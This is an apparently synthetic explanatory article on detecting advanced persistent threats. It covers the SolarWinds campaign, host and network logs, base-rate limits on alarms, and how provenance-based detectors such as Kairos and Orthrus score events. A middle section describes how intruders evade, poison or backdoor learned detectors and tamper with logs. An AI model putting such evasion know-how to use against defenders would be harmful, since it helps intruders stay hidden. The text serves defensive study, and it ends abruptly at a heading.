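# Predicting advanced persistent threats when the detection models can themselves be attacked

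## What advanced persistent threats are and how networks are watched

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a well-resourced intruder, or that intruder's campaign, aimed at long-term, hidden access to a chosen target. Many of these intruders work for intelligence services and seek to steal information, though the same access would also allow sabotage. The *advanced persistent threat* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds that such an intruder keeps trying for the same goals over a long time, adapts its methods when defenders push back, and works to keep as much contact with the target as those goals demand. This adaptation matters for machine learning because defenders increasingly train models to detect intruders in a network's records, and an adaptive intruder will study those models and try to evade them, as it would any other defense.

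Ordinary criminal intrusions move much faster than espionage. A gang that encrypts a company's files reveals itself when it demands a ransom, so it gains little from hiding for months. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), put the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another at 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Espionage cases in the same report had a median dwell time (the time between first access and discovery) of 122 days. Both firms sell detection and count only the cases they see, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but sampling doesn't explain a gap between seconds and months.

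### The SolarWinds compromise, stage by stage

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose program Orion lets organisations monitor their own networks. The intruder first broke into SolarWinds itself. In May 2021, the company traced the intruder's access back to at least nine months before a test run in October 2019, which agrees with the January 2019 date in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. SolarWinds never established how the intruder got in. From February 2020, the intruder inserted malicious code into Orion while the company's automated system was assembling it. SolarWinds then signed the result and shipped it as a routine update from late March to early June. In April 2021, the US and UK governments attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

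*Entry* happened when a customer installed that update. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received it, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruder hacked fewer than 100 through it. Some customers never installed the update they had downloaded, and others ran it on servers with no internet access. On the remaining servers, the hidden program, or implant, stayed inactive for about two weeks, then gathered information about its surroundings and sent it to the intruder, who decided whether the victim was worth pursuing.

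On the chosen networks, the intruder built a *foothold* that did not depend on Orion. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) describes how the Orion implant wrote a second implant to disk and had an unrelated Windows process start it later. Defenders who found the second implant would therefore not be led straight back to the first. Microsoft estimates that the intruder spent about a month choosing victims and preparing these implants, and that hands-on work started as early as May 2020.

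*Privilege escalation* means gaining rights beyond those that came with the first access. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the standard list of attack techniques, describes an example in *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023). The intruder stole passwords and private keys, used administrators' accounts, and forged login tokens to pose as legitimate users and skip the second login check. Those credentials allowed *lateral movement* from machine to machine over the same remote-access services that a company's own administrators use. *Collection* included source code, internal wikis, and the email of executives and IT staff. For *exfiltration*, the removal of the data, the intruder packed stolen email into password-protected archives and downloaded them over ordinary encrypted web connections.

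Other papers divide the sequence differently. *Combating Advanced Persistent Threats* (Wang, Liu and Su, 2023) uses four steps and places persistence after lateral movement. Intruders also return to earlier stages, since each new machine may yield credentials that open more machines. The stages are therefore better treated as names for kinds of activity than as a fixed order, which matters for models that forecast the next stage.

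Late in 2020 the security company FireEye, itself a victim, noticed an anomalous login that had triggered an employee's multifactor authentication, the second check after a password. Its investigators traced the intrusion to the Orion update and published their findings on 13 December. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) later reviewed the public evidence from the viewpoint of an energy company and listed more than 200 observable signs that preceded that disclosure. It rated nearly all of them as easy enough to perceive, but that judgement was made with hindsight, and thousands of organisations had missed them for months. Many of the signs could have been recorded at the time but were hard to pick out.

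### What defenders record

The most detailed records are host audit logs, in which a single machine's operating system records each time a process starts another process, reads or writes a file, or opens a network connection. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Are we there yet?*, a study of how companies use these logs, write each event as a triple of subject, operation and object, such as "process A, writes, file B". Because the same process or file appears in many triples, they form a provenance graph, in which the recorded events link processes, files and network connections. An analyst can trace a suspicious file back through the graph to the process that wrote it, and then to whatever started that process.

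In the SolarWinds attack, an unrelated Windows process started the intruder's second implant, so a family tree of processes would show no link between the implant and Orion. A provenance graph can link them through the file that the Orion process wrote and another process later loaded. This only works if the log recorded both events, and complete logging puts a heavy load on the monitored machines. All ten security managers whom Dong and colleagues interviewed complained of this load, and the study cites a standard Linux collector that can add as much as 821% to an application's running time.

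Network flows are much less detailed. A flow record shows which of two machines contacted the other, when, for how long and with how much data, but usually not the content. Login records are less detailed still, holding little more than an account, a source machine, a destination machine and a time. Flows offer better coverage because a defender can collect them from the network without installing anything on the communicating machines. This is useful because Kutscher reports that espionage groups now deliberately settle on routers and remote-access gateways, which typically cannot run the monitoring software used on laptops and servers.

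Each type of record shows different stages of an attack. Idaho National Laboratory expects host monitoring to reveal techniques that change files, and network monitoring to reveal remote entry and the traffic an intruder uses to control implants. In the SolarWinds case, a host log could have recorded the second implant being written to the machine, flow records could have shown the implant contacting an outside server, and login records could have shown the intruder moving through the network with stolen accounts.

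### Three ways to search the records

A signature matches a trace that somebody has already seen, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of an intruder's server. Security staff call these traces indicators of compromise. They are easy to search for and quick to share, but they failed against most of the SolarWinds campaign because the intruder deliberately avoided reusing them. Microsoft found that no two copies of the second implant's communication component shared a server domain, and that file names, folders and timestamps also differed from machine to machine. A trace from one machine was therefore little help in finding the intruder on another, even within the same organisation. The tainted Orion files were easier to find because thousands of customers had received the same few versions, so everyone could look for them once FireEye had published the details.

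Hand-written rules describe behaviour instead of a particular trace. A rule might raise an alarm when a web server starts a command shell, whatever the files are called. Some research systems write their rules over provenance graphs. *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Cai, Wang and colleagues, cites SLEUTH and HOLMES. SLEUTH tags processes and files and raises alarms according to how the tagged items interact. HOLMES maps chains of events onto the stages of an attack. But somebody has to think of a behaviour before they can write a rule for it. Seven of the ten managers in the study by Dong and colleagues named incomplete rule sets as a limitation of their tools, and seven named too many false alarms.

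Learned anomaly detection aims to catch attacks without prior knowledge of them. A model trains on records of normal activity, then gives each new event, node or period an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from that normal activity. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Provenance-based detectors apply this method to graphs built from host logs, and network-flow detectors apply it to summaries of traffic or logins between machines. Kutscher urges defenders to move from static indicators towards this kind of detection, which is sensible advice against an intruder who never reuses a file name. Its weakness is that harmless activity, such as a new employee's logins or a software upgrade, can also be unusual, while an intruder can imitate normal activity. The SolarWinds intruder named its files after genuine Windows components and logged in with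 real accounts.

### Detecting, reconstructing and predicting

Detection means determining whether an intrusion is under way, and it produces an alarm or a score. Noticing the odd login at FireEye was detection. Reconstruction starts from the alarm and traces how the intruder got in and what else they touched. It produces a connected history, such as the path from that login back to the Orion update. Prediction means estimating what the intruder will do next. For example, an intruder who has a foothold and a stolen administrator's password might move to another server, get into the mail system or start removing data.

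Research papers often conflate detection, reconstruction and prediction, though success at one is little evidence of success at the others. A detector can flag a malicious process without showing the analyst where it came from, and even a perfect reconstruction of the attack can come after the data has been stolen. Prediction depends on both detection and reconstruction because a forecast requires an estimate of the stage the intruder has reached, and any error in that estimate affects the forecast.

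### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose a detector scores 10,000 logins, ten of which were made by an intruder. In many real networks, the intruder's share would be smaller, which would make the defender's job harder.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious logins | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless logins | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |
| All logins | 48 | 9,952 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 8 of 48, or about 17%. Recall is the share of malicious items caught, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged, here 40 of 9,990, or 0.4%. Even with such a low false positive rate, the detector looks poor to the analyst, because five out of six alarms are false.

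Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a higher threshold flagged only five malicious and five harmless logins, precision would rise to 50% and the false positive rate would fall to 0.05%, but recall would drop to 50%. Any one of these figures therefore means very little without its threshold.

A detector's scores also depend on what the evaluators count. Cai and colleagues note that studies compute precision and recall over nodes or edges of a graph, over time windows, or over whole attacks, and a detector that finds one node in each attack would score perfectly over whole attacks but very poorly over nodes or edges. The ordinary formulas also count catching exfiltration as much as catching entry, so Cai and colleagues propose weights that shrink as the attack proceeds, which makes early detections count for more.

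### How an intruder can attack a learned detector

A learned detector gives an intruder more to attack than a list of signatures does. The most direct target is the input at run time. Evasion means changing an attack's observable behaviour so that a trained detector does not flag it, and a mimicry attack does this by adding activity that resembles the system's normal behaviour. In the National Academies workshop record *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, from around 2019, the computer scientist Yevgeniy Vorobeychik described an attack that hides harmless-looking content in a part of a PDF file that PDF readers ignore. The document looks the same on screen, but the detector's measurements shift towards "harmless". An intruder in a network needs what Vorobeychik called a realizable attack, which changes the actual file and leaves its malicious function working, rather than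 one that alters only the model's numerical inputs.

Poisoning corrupts the data from which the detector learns. Wenke Lee, who moderated the same panel, recalled fooling a model for detecting computer worms by sending fake network traffic alongside the real attack, so that the model learned from both. A more selective form plants a backdoor, a hidden rule in the poisoned model that treats any input carrying a chosen pattern as harmless. (Security staff also use "backdoor" for a remote-access program like the Orion implant, which is a different thing.)

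Attackers also target the logs, and a detection model cannot score events that never reach it. Microsoft found that the SolarWinds intruder turned off event logging before intensive work on a machine and turned it back on afterwards. MITRE reports that the intruder also changed the timestamps of its files to match those of genuine Windows files and deleted the traces of its email exports.

How well any of this works depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the algorithm and the data. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's output and draws inferences from it. Many cases fall in between. For example, an attacker may know the type of model from a published paper and have similar data to train a copy on. Lee described the black-box method for a detector that filters traffic. The attacker sends test packets, notes which get through, works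 out what the model accepts, and pads the attack until it fits. A detector that only alerts an analyst reveals less, although an attacker who can read the IT staff's email, as the SolarWinds intruder did, may still learn what was detected. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, is the hardest to defend against and the one a fair test should assume.

### The public test data

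Companies rarely publish their logs, so most experiments rely on a few public collections. The DARPA Transparent Computing data comes from a programme of the US military's research agency, in which hired attackers broke into machines running provenance recorders. OpTC, from the same agency, uses this approach on a network of hundreds of Windows machines and includes both host events and network traffic. The LANL data contains 58 days of anonymised records from the working network of Los Alamos National Laboratory, mostly logins, process starts and network flows, with the logins of an authorised attack team marked. Provenance-based detectors mostly use the DARPA collections, and studies of lateral movement often use LANL.

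All of these datasets have faults that affect the scores. For example, Cai and colleagues note that the normal activity in Transparent Computing is scripted and repetitive. They also know of no dataset with real traces of an attacker trying to fool a provenance-based detector, so researchers edit existing recordings to simulate such attacks.

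## Why long, quiet intrusions are hard to detect

In the earlier example, the intruder made one login in a thousand, and five alarms in six were false even though the detector flagged only 0.4% of harmless logins. The base rate is the share of observed activity that is malicious. A patient intruder in a large network can keep it far below one in a thousand, which makes most alarms false almost regardless of how good the model is.

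### The base rate

Suppose a company's machines start 1,000,000 processes, ten of which belong to an intruder. A detector with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches, on average, 9.9 of the ten malicious processes and flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. About ten of its 1,010 alarms are correct, a precision of about 1%.

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

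precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

An alarm has even odds of being right when the two terms in the denominator are equal. When malicious activity is rare, this requires *f* to be about *b* times *r*. Here, *f* must be about 0.00001 × 0.99, or 0.001%, so the detector can flag only about one harmless process in 100,000. Better recall can't offset a higher rate of false alarms, because recall is already almost 100%.

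When intrusions are rare, the false positive rate limits how reliable a detector's alarms can be. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small office network that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of the alarms from a detector with perfect recall would be correct. Cutting recall to 70% would lower that to 58%, while raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%.

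Staff may stop responding to alarms long before precision gets that low. In the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson cites research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, suggesting that most people have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. He knew of no such experiments with security staff.

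Axelsson acknowledged that his traffic figures were assumptions, and the calculation treats every alarm separately. An analyst doesn't need to find all ten malicious processes, since one can lead to the others. Someone who checked the 1,010 alarms in random order would reach the first real one after about 90 checks, which is tedious but possible. A slow intruder makes this much harder. If the million processes are one day's activity and the intruder spreads the ten malicious ones over 100 days, the same detector raises about 100,000 false alarms along with the ten real ones.

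### Evidence cut into separate windows

Grouping related alarms would help, but many detectors divide the record into time windows to keep the graphs manageable, which splits a slow attack across several windows. *CLIProv* (2025), which matches logs against written threat reports, describes how a short window can miss steps of the attack and cut the causal links between events, while a long one brings in irrelevant activity that hides them. Attackers also lengthen the gaps between steps on purpose.

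*SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how host-based detectors handle time, gives the example of CrossGuard, which examines 15-minute windows. The attack steps in CrossGuard's own industrial test network were 45 to 75 minutes apart, so no window could hold two consecutive steps. Its designers left a central log-management system to link the steps, but did not specify that system. Even a week-long window could not have held both the installation of the SolarWinds implant and its first activity two weeks later.

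Some detectors carry a memory from one window to the next, but they still have to recognise which fragments belong together. *TGL-APT* (2026) points out that a long campaign may also move between processes, files and network addresses. The second fragment may then share no obvious item with the first. Shrinking the graph allows it to cover a longer period, but can discard the few events that mattered.

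### Timestamps from different machines

Sorting all the records by timestamp can put the fragments in the wrong order if the machines' clocks disagree. Heinzl and Nissl give an example in which someone reads a stored credential on host A and a login occurs on host B. The intruder may have stolen the credential on A and used it on B, but only if the reading came before the login.

Suppose each clock may be wrong by up to ten seconds in either direction. Host A records the reading at 12:00:05, and host B records the login at 12:00:17. The reading could have happened as late as 12:00:15 and the login as early as 12:00:07, so the login may have come first. The order is certain only if the timestamps differ by more than the sum of the two possible errors, here 20 seconds.

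A clock error of ten seconds is plausible. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers that found only about 74% within ten seconds of a reference clock. The study is old, and companies can synchronise their machines much better than public web servers of the time. But someone still has to state how large the remaining error is. The review checked 160 papers in full text, and no designer of a system in its sample gives a figure. Some designers of older alert-linking systems required synchronised clocks, whereas designers of current provenance-based detectors mostly assume the recorded times are correct.

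A timestamp may also show either when an event happened or when its record reached a central collector, so a delayed record can appear out of order. Records can also be missing, so someone may have logged in to a host that has no record of it. Of 52 papers on detectors that use host events, none specifies when its conclusions would still hold if records were delayed or missing.

Where the logs contain causal links, these are more reliable than timestamps for ordering events. A machine can't receive a message before another machine sends it, so a matched pair of trustworthy send and receive records establishes the order even if the clocks are wrong. To prove the theft, the analyst must also show that the credential read on A was the one used on B, and Heinzl and Nissl note that a login record alone does not show this.

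The review contains no experiment on how often clock errors cause a detector to miss an attack. An error of a few seconds hardly matters when steps are days apart, but it matters most when automated steps follow each other quickly on different machines, which can also happen during a long intrusion.

### Legitimate tools and missing records

Intruders reduce the number of odd events by using software already on the machines, a practice known as living off the land. PowerShell, the Windows tool for running commands and scripts, is a common choice. Heinzl and Nissl note that such tools produce graphs that closely resemble those of ordinary administration. A process that connects to ten servers and changes settings on each might belong to an intruder or to an administrator installing an update.

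Both rules and learned detectors can mistake harmless activity for an attack. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) notes that rules against remote-access tools can produce many false alarms because administrators use the same tools. Learned models don't need handwritten rules, but they flag rare, harmless events such as software upgrades. *PIDSMaker* (2026), a toolkit for building and comparing provenance-based detectors, notes that public test data rarely label such events as unusual but harmless, so researchers can't easily measure how well a detector distinguishes them from attacks.

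Other parts of an intrusion never reach the detector because they happen on equipment it doesn't monitor. This equipment often includes routers, remote-access gateways and hypervisors, the systems that run many virtual machines on one physical computer. Organisations often leave these devices out of their inventories and central logging. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign in which suspected China-linked groups kept a remote-access program on such equipment. In at least two cases, the intruders copied the virtual machines of key servers and took files from the copies without switching them on, so the security software on them never ran. The management system logged the copying, but this helps only defenders who collect that log.

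Those intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the records of the first ten months would usually have expired by the time anyone looked. Yoder and colleagues report that in many cases they could no longer find traces of the first entry. When a security company publishes a new sign of an intrusion, its customers can look for it only in the logs they still have. Some intruders also delete logs rather than wait for them to expire.

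### What dwell-time figures leave out

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median dwell time at 14 days in the firm's 2025 investigations, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and so begin with legitimate access. In each of these two groups, more than half the cases with a known duration therefore lasted longer than a 90-day log would cover.

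The overall median of 14 days includes ransomware cases, and in 44% of those the attackers themselves told the victim about the intrusion. Across all investigations, attackers told 14% of victims and outside organisations told another 34%. The median therefore partly reflects how quickly criminals demand money, and is a poor guide to how long a spy can stay hidden.

The median excludes undiscovered intrusions, such as one in which the intruder stole documents for two years and left unnoticed. An intruder who is still inside will be counted only if somebody finds them. The longest intrusions are probably the most likely to be missing, so the true median for espionage may well be higher than 122 days, although some short intrusions are missing too. Lost logs add uncertainty because investigators may be able to date only the earliest surviving trace, which may be later than the first access.

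A rising median dwell time doesn't necessarily mean that detection is getting worse. Finding an intruder who has been hidden for a year is a success, but it pushes the median up. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases it handled, which is a change in the mix of cases.

### Normal activity keeps changing

The company also changes during a months-long intrusion. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, describes how new services, different user habits and rebuilt infrastructure make current traffic differ from the traffic the model was trained on, a problem called concept drift. A model that isn't updated becomes less accurate, and harmless new activity can start to look suspicious.

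Even detectors with excellent scores can perform worse when normal activity changes. *CAShift* (2025) tested log-based detectors for cloud systems under such shifts. The best model was almost perfect in most scenarios, yet its performance fell significantly under one kind of shift. Retraining on newer data generally helped, but it could weaken detection on the old data, which is a problem for a company that still runs old systems beside new ones.

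Many operators retrain when a statistical test shows that the traffic has changed. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* found that, in some configurations, the new model was worse than the old one even when the test was right. One fragile type of classifier lost more than it gained from retraining, while sturdier types, including random forests, did not. Operators therefore need to compare the old and new models fairly before replacing the old one. If an intruder is already in the network, retraining may also lead the model to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

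### Five detectors on a company's own data

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested how much these difficulties matter outside the public datasets. They took logs from users of two security services run by a large technology company, one with about 5,000 Windows users and the other with about 10,000 Linux users. They ran five published provenance-based detectors (Magic, Flash, Orthrus, Kairos and NodLink) on this data with the original settings and default thresholds.

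The real activity was much less repetitive than the standard test data. In the DARPA recordings, for over 96% of processes, less than a fifth of the log entries were unfamiliar based on earlier activity. On a real host, this was true of only about 65% of processes, and for about 20%, all the entries were unfamiliar.

The study's main measure is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold is loosened. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, harmless items tend to score higher than malicious ones.

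The researchers first staged one attack on a Windows test machine and one on a Linux test machine, then varied the source of the training data. They also tested two attacks that had happened to real users. The table gives the AUC for each test.

| Training data and test | Magic | Flash | Orthrus | Kairos | NodLink | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows test machine, same machine | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
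| Real user's Windows machine, Windows test machine | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Linux test machine, Windows test machine | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Linux test machine, same machine | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Windows test machine, Linux test machine | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Real mining attack | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
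| Real information theft | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

On the Windows test machine, the mean AUC fell by 27 percentage points when the training data came from another Windows computer, and by 38 points when it came from Linux. Xiao and colleagues attribute the first fall to the real user's downloads and network connections. The attacker did similar things, so a model trained to treat them as normal rated the attack as less unusual. In the Linux test, the mean AUC rose from 0.51, little better than chance, with Linux training data to 0.64 with Windows data, which were more varied. Each platform had only one staged attack, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their exact size.

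A good AUC did not guarantee useful alarms either. On the Windows test machine, Kairos had an AUC of 0.94 and caught 42 of 44 malicious items, but it also raised 2,821 false alarms, so its precision was about 1.5%. Orthrus ranked the items even better, but with its strict alarm threshold it caught only one of the 44 and raised about three false alarms.

The mining attack hijacked more than 2,000 cloud machines to generate cryptocurrency. The researchers picked one machine at random, trained the detectors on data from the four days before the attack, and tested them on the attack's first day. NodLink caught 86% of the malicious processes because their encoded command lines were unusual, but it raised nearly 40,000 false alarms. Magic caught 39% of the malicious items, and the other three detectors caught less than 2%.

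The information theft is closer to an APT, since the intruder was on the machine before anyone installed a detector. NodLink again did far better than the other detectors, catching about 11 of 12 malicious processes with about 1,500 false alarms. Training it on clean data from the Windows test machine instead lowered its AUC from 0.94 to 0.55, because that data didn't match the user's own activity. The researchers had found both attacks by checking alerts from hand-written rules, so the test doesn't show whether the detectors would catch attacks that such rules miss.

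Xiao and colleagues also ran the detectors for a week on a machine with constantly changing activity and no attack. Orthrus flagged under 1% of the harmless items and Kairos under 12%, but Magic, Flash and NodLink flagged more than 23%. About half the false alarms from Magic and Flash came from activity that appeared only rarely in the training data, such as a system process that ran over 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. Others came from new behaviour, including a user downloading many images during an online meeting. NodLink relies heavily on text, and its false alarms came mostly from changed file names, commands and network addresses.

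To reduce NodLink's false alarms, the researchers grouped processes with similar behaviour and treated every group of more than 20 as harmless. This cut its false positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. There were about a third as many groups as false alarms, so checking one process from each group would save an analyst about two-thirds of the work. But at a 10% rate, 10,000 harmless processes would still produce 1,000 false alarms.

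The researchers did not report how many real attacks the filter would discard. In the mining case, NodLink's 27,329 correct alarms came from only 112 distinct programs or other items, many of which had run repeatedly. An attack that repeats itself like this could form a large group, which the filter would dismiss as harmless.

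## How detectors learn normal behaviour from system and network records

A learned provenance-based detector must turn the graph of log events into numbers before it can score anything. Detectors differ mainly in how much of an event's surroundings those numbers capture. Every design discards some information, because comparing each event with everything that came before would take far too much computation. Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018) note in *HOLMES* that a single host can generate tens of millions of events a day.

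### From a log excerpt to an alarm

*Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) gives a log excerpt from nginx, a program that serves web pages. While handling one request, nginx receives data from a network address, opens the file index.html, reads it, sends data back to the same address, and closes the file. These five events become five edges between three nodes: the nginx process, the file and the network address. Each edge has a time and a type, such as "read" or "send".

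Detectors keep only some kinds of event. The detector in *KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) uses nine: a process can start, close or clone another process; read, write, open or execute a file; and send or receive data over a network connection. It ignores a change to a file's permissions, even if the log recorded it.

The detector converts each node's text into a vector, a list of numbers that the model can process. Kairos breaks a path such as /home/admin/clean into /home, /home/admin and the full path, converts each piece into a vector of 16 numbers, and adds the vectors together. Two files in the same folder share most of these pieces, so their vectors are similar. Orthrus instead uses word2vec, a standard language-processing method that learns similar vectors for words that appear in similar contexts.

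The training data should contain no attacks, so the model can't learn what an attack looks like. Kairos and Orthrus train it on a substitute task: predicting the type of each event from what is known about the two nodes it connects. For an event between nginx and index.html, Kairos outputs nine probabilities that add up to 1. The anomaly score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the type that actually occurred:

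score = −ln *p*(observed type)

If the model gives "read" a probability of 0.9 because nginx usually reads its pages, a read scores −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If an intruder takes over nginx and alters a page, the log shows a write, to which the model may have given a probability of only 0.01. That event scores about 4.6. Giving all nine event types equal probability would score every event at about 2.2, so a score of 4.6 means the model gave the write a much lower probability than a blind guess would. Training uses the same formula and adjusts the model to make harmless events score as low as possible.

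This score measures how surprising the type of event is, given that the two nodes interacted, but doesn't directly measure how surprising the interaction itself is. If nginx reads a confidential file for the first time, a model may still predict "read" with confidence, because processes mostly read such files, and the event will get a low score.

The last step is to set the alarm threshold. Orthrus uses the highest score in a validation set, which is harmless data that the model did not train on. If that maximum were 3.8, the write to index.html would raise an alarm. This method avoids choosing a number by hand, but a single very unusual event in the validation data can push the threshold above the scores of real attacks. Such a high threshold may be why Orthrus caught so little of the staged Windows attack in the study by Xiao and colleagues.

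### Unicorn: summaries of a machine's whole history

*UNICORN* (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) summarises the entire provenance graph at regular intervals and measures how far each summary is from those of normal operation, rather than predicting event types.

Unicorn first gives every node a label. It then replaces each label with a new one that combines the old label with those of the incoming edges and the nodes they come from. After one round, the label on the nginx process also records that data came in from a network address. Further rounds add information from more distant nodes, up to three steps back in most of the experiments. Unicorn then builds a histogram of how often each label occurs. Two normal runs of the same server rarely produce identical graphs, but their histograms should be similar.

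Widening the neighbourhood covered by Unicorn's labels from one step back to three reduced its false alarms from 96 to two on 125 harmless graphs from a public set of browsing recordings.

Old events gradually lose weight in the histogram. An event counts for *e*^(−λΔ*t*), where Δ*t* grows with the number of events since and λ sets the rate of decay. Han and colleagues found that no decay and almost immediate decay both worked poorly, and settled on a λ of 0.02. Waiting for the first step of an attack to fade may not help an intruder, because if a new process descends from that step, its label includes the old event again at full weight. But labels trace back only a limited number of steps, so a longer chain of intermediate files and processes can still keep the old event out of the new process's label.

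New labels keep appearing as the machine runs, so the histogram has no fixed size. Unicorn compresses it into a sketch of 2,000 numbers that roughly preserves the similarity between histograms. To compare two histograms, it scales each one to add up to 1, finds the smaller and larger share for each label, and divides the sum of the smaller shares by the sum of the larger ones. The result ranges from 0 for histograms with no labels in common to 1 for identical histograms. If three labels have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one histogram and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in another, the similarity is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67.

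During training, Unicorn groups similar sketches into states, such as starting up or serving requests, and records the order in which the states occur. After training, it raises an alarm if a new sketch fits neither the current state nor a permitted next state in any of the training runs. Detection also depends on the interval between sketches. In a simulated attack on a software-building server, taking a sketch every 3,000 events worked best, while taking one every 500 events caught no attacks because neighbouring sketches were too similar.

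Unicorn does not update its model of normal activity after training, which stops an intruder from slowly shifting that model. However, it raises more false alarms when normal behaviour changes (concept drift), until someone retrains it on data known to be clean. Han and colleagues designed it for servers with steady, well-defined tasks and acknowledge that workstations are harder.

The fixed-size sketch makes it practical to follow a machine from start-up to shutdown, and memory use stayed below 700 MB with the preferred settings. But the sketch does not show which events made it unusual. Cheng and colleagues point out that an alarm refers to an entire provenance graph, so an analyst may have to search millions of edges for the attack. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) describe Unicorn and several similar detectors as following the same steps: split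 the graph into small pieces, encode them as a vector, measure the distance to the nearest normal vector, and compare that distance with a threshold. The paper argues that each of these designs gives up historical context for efficiency, which makes it easier for an intruder to hide.

### Kairos and Orthrus: scoring each event in context

Kairos can point to individual events because it scores every one of them. It gives each node a memory of 100 numbers, all zero when the node first appears. When an event occurs, a graph neural network combines the memories of the two nodes involved with those of a sample of their neighbours. A second, smaller network turns the result into the nine probabilities. Kairos updates the two nodes' memories only after this prediction, because otherwise they would already contain the answer. The update uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns how much old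 information to keep and how much new information to add.

The model's record of what a process has done is meant to catch intruders who hide inside a legitimate program. In one DARPA exercise, the attacker broke in through the Firefox browser, left hidden programs on the machine, and a few days later injected code into a mail process. The process kept its name but began scanning the network for ways into other machines. Mail programs routinely open network connections, so a single connection may look normal, but comparing it with the process's earlier activity gives the model a better chance of noticing the change.

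Kairos does not raise an alarm for each odd event, since harmless software produces many of them. It divides the record into 15-minute windows and looks for nodes that are both anomalous and rare. An anomalous node has at least one event that scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's mean. Rarity depends on how many of the earlier harmless windows contained the node:

rarity = ln(*N* / (*N*ᵥ + 1))

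Here *N* is the total number of windows and *N*ᵥ is the number in which the node appeared. With 400 windows, a node has a rarity of 0 if it appeared in 399 of them and about 6 if it never appeared. Rarity partly makes up for the weakness of predicting only event types, because a file that nobody has used before counts as rare even if a read was the expected event.

Kairos tries to reconnect a slow attack that is split across time windows by putting windows that share a suspicious node into the same queue, however far apart they are. Each window's score is the mean of its unusually high event scores, and the queue's score is the product of its windows' scores. Five linked windows that score 3 each give a queue score of 243, whereas one isolated window gives 3. Multiplying the scores gives persistent activity a high score, but it does the same for a harmless program that keeps behaving oddly.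 The method can also fail if the intruder returns through different processes and files, because the windows may then share no suspicious node.

Once a queue passes the threshold, Kairos groups the queue's high-scoring events into small graphs for the analyst. For the Firefox attack, it reduced 32.4 million edges to 29, which an analyst can read in a few minutes. The graph missed some of the attacker's actions and included a few that were not in DARPA's description.

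Orthrus uses a similar network but reports individual nodes instead of windows. It describes each node using the most recent events connected to it, weighted by attention, a learned measure of each event's relevance. If three events have raw relevance values of 2, 1 and 0, the standard formula gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model can therefore give most of the weight to one relevant event instead of weighting all events equally.

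After applying its threshold, Orthrus divides the flagged nodes into two groups by score and reports only the more abnormal group. It then follows causal links from those nodes to find the likely entry and exit points of the attack. The grouping removes many false alarms, but *PIDSMaker* warns that clustering steps of this kind can assume that an attack is present. If several harmless nodes exceed the threshold when there is no attack, Orthrus will still report the more abnormal group.

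Kairos and Orthrus both reduce computation by limiting the history they consult. Kairos summarises everything a node has done in 100 numbers and, in its main experiments, uses neighbourhoods of size 20. Orthrus uses a limited number of recent events. On a busy web server, those events might cover only a few seconds, so they would not include a step the intruder took last week. Even with these limits, the models need a lot of computation. Bilot and Pasquier (2025) argue in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* that running such a model after every new event does not scale as the number of machines grows.

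### Velox: names without the graph

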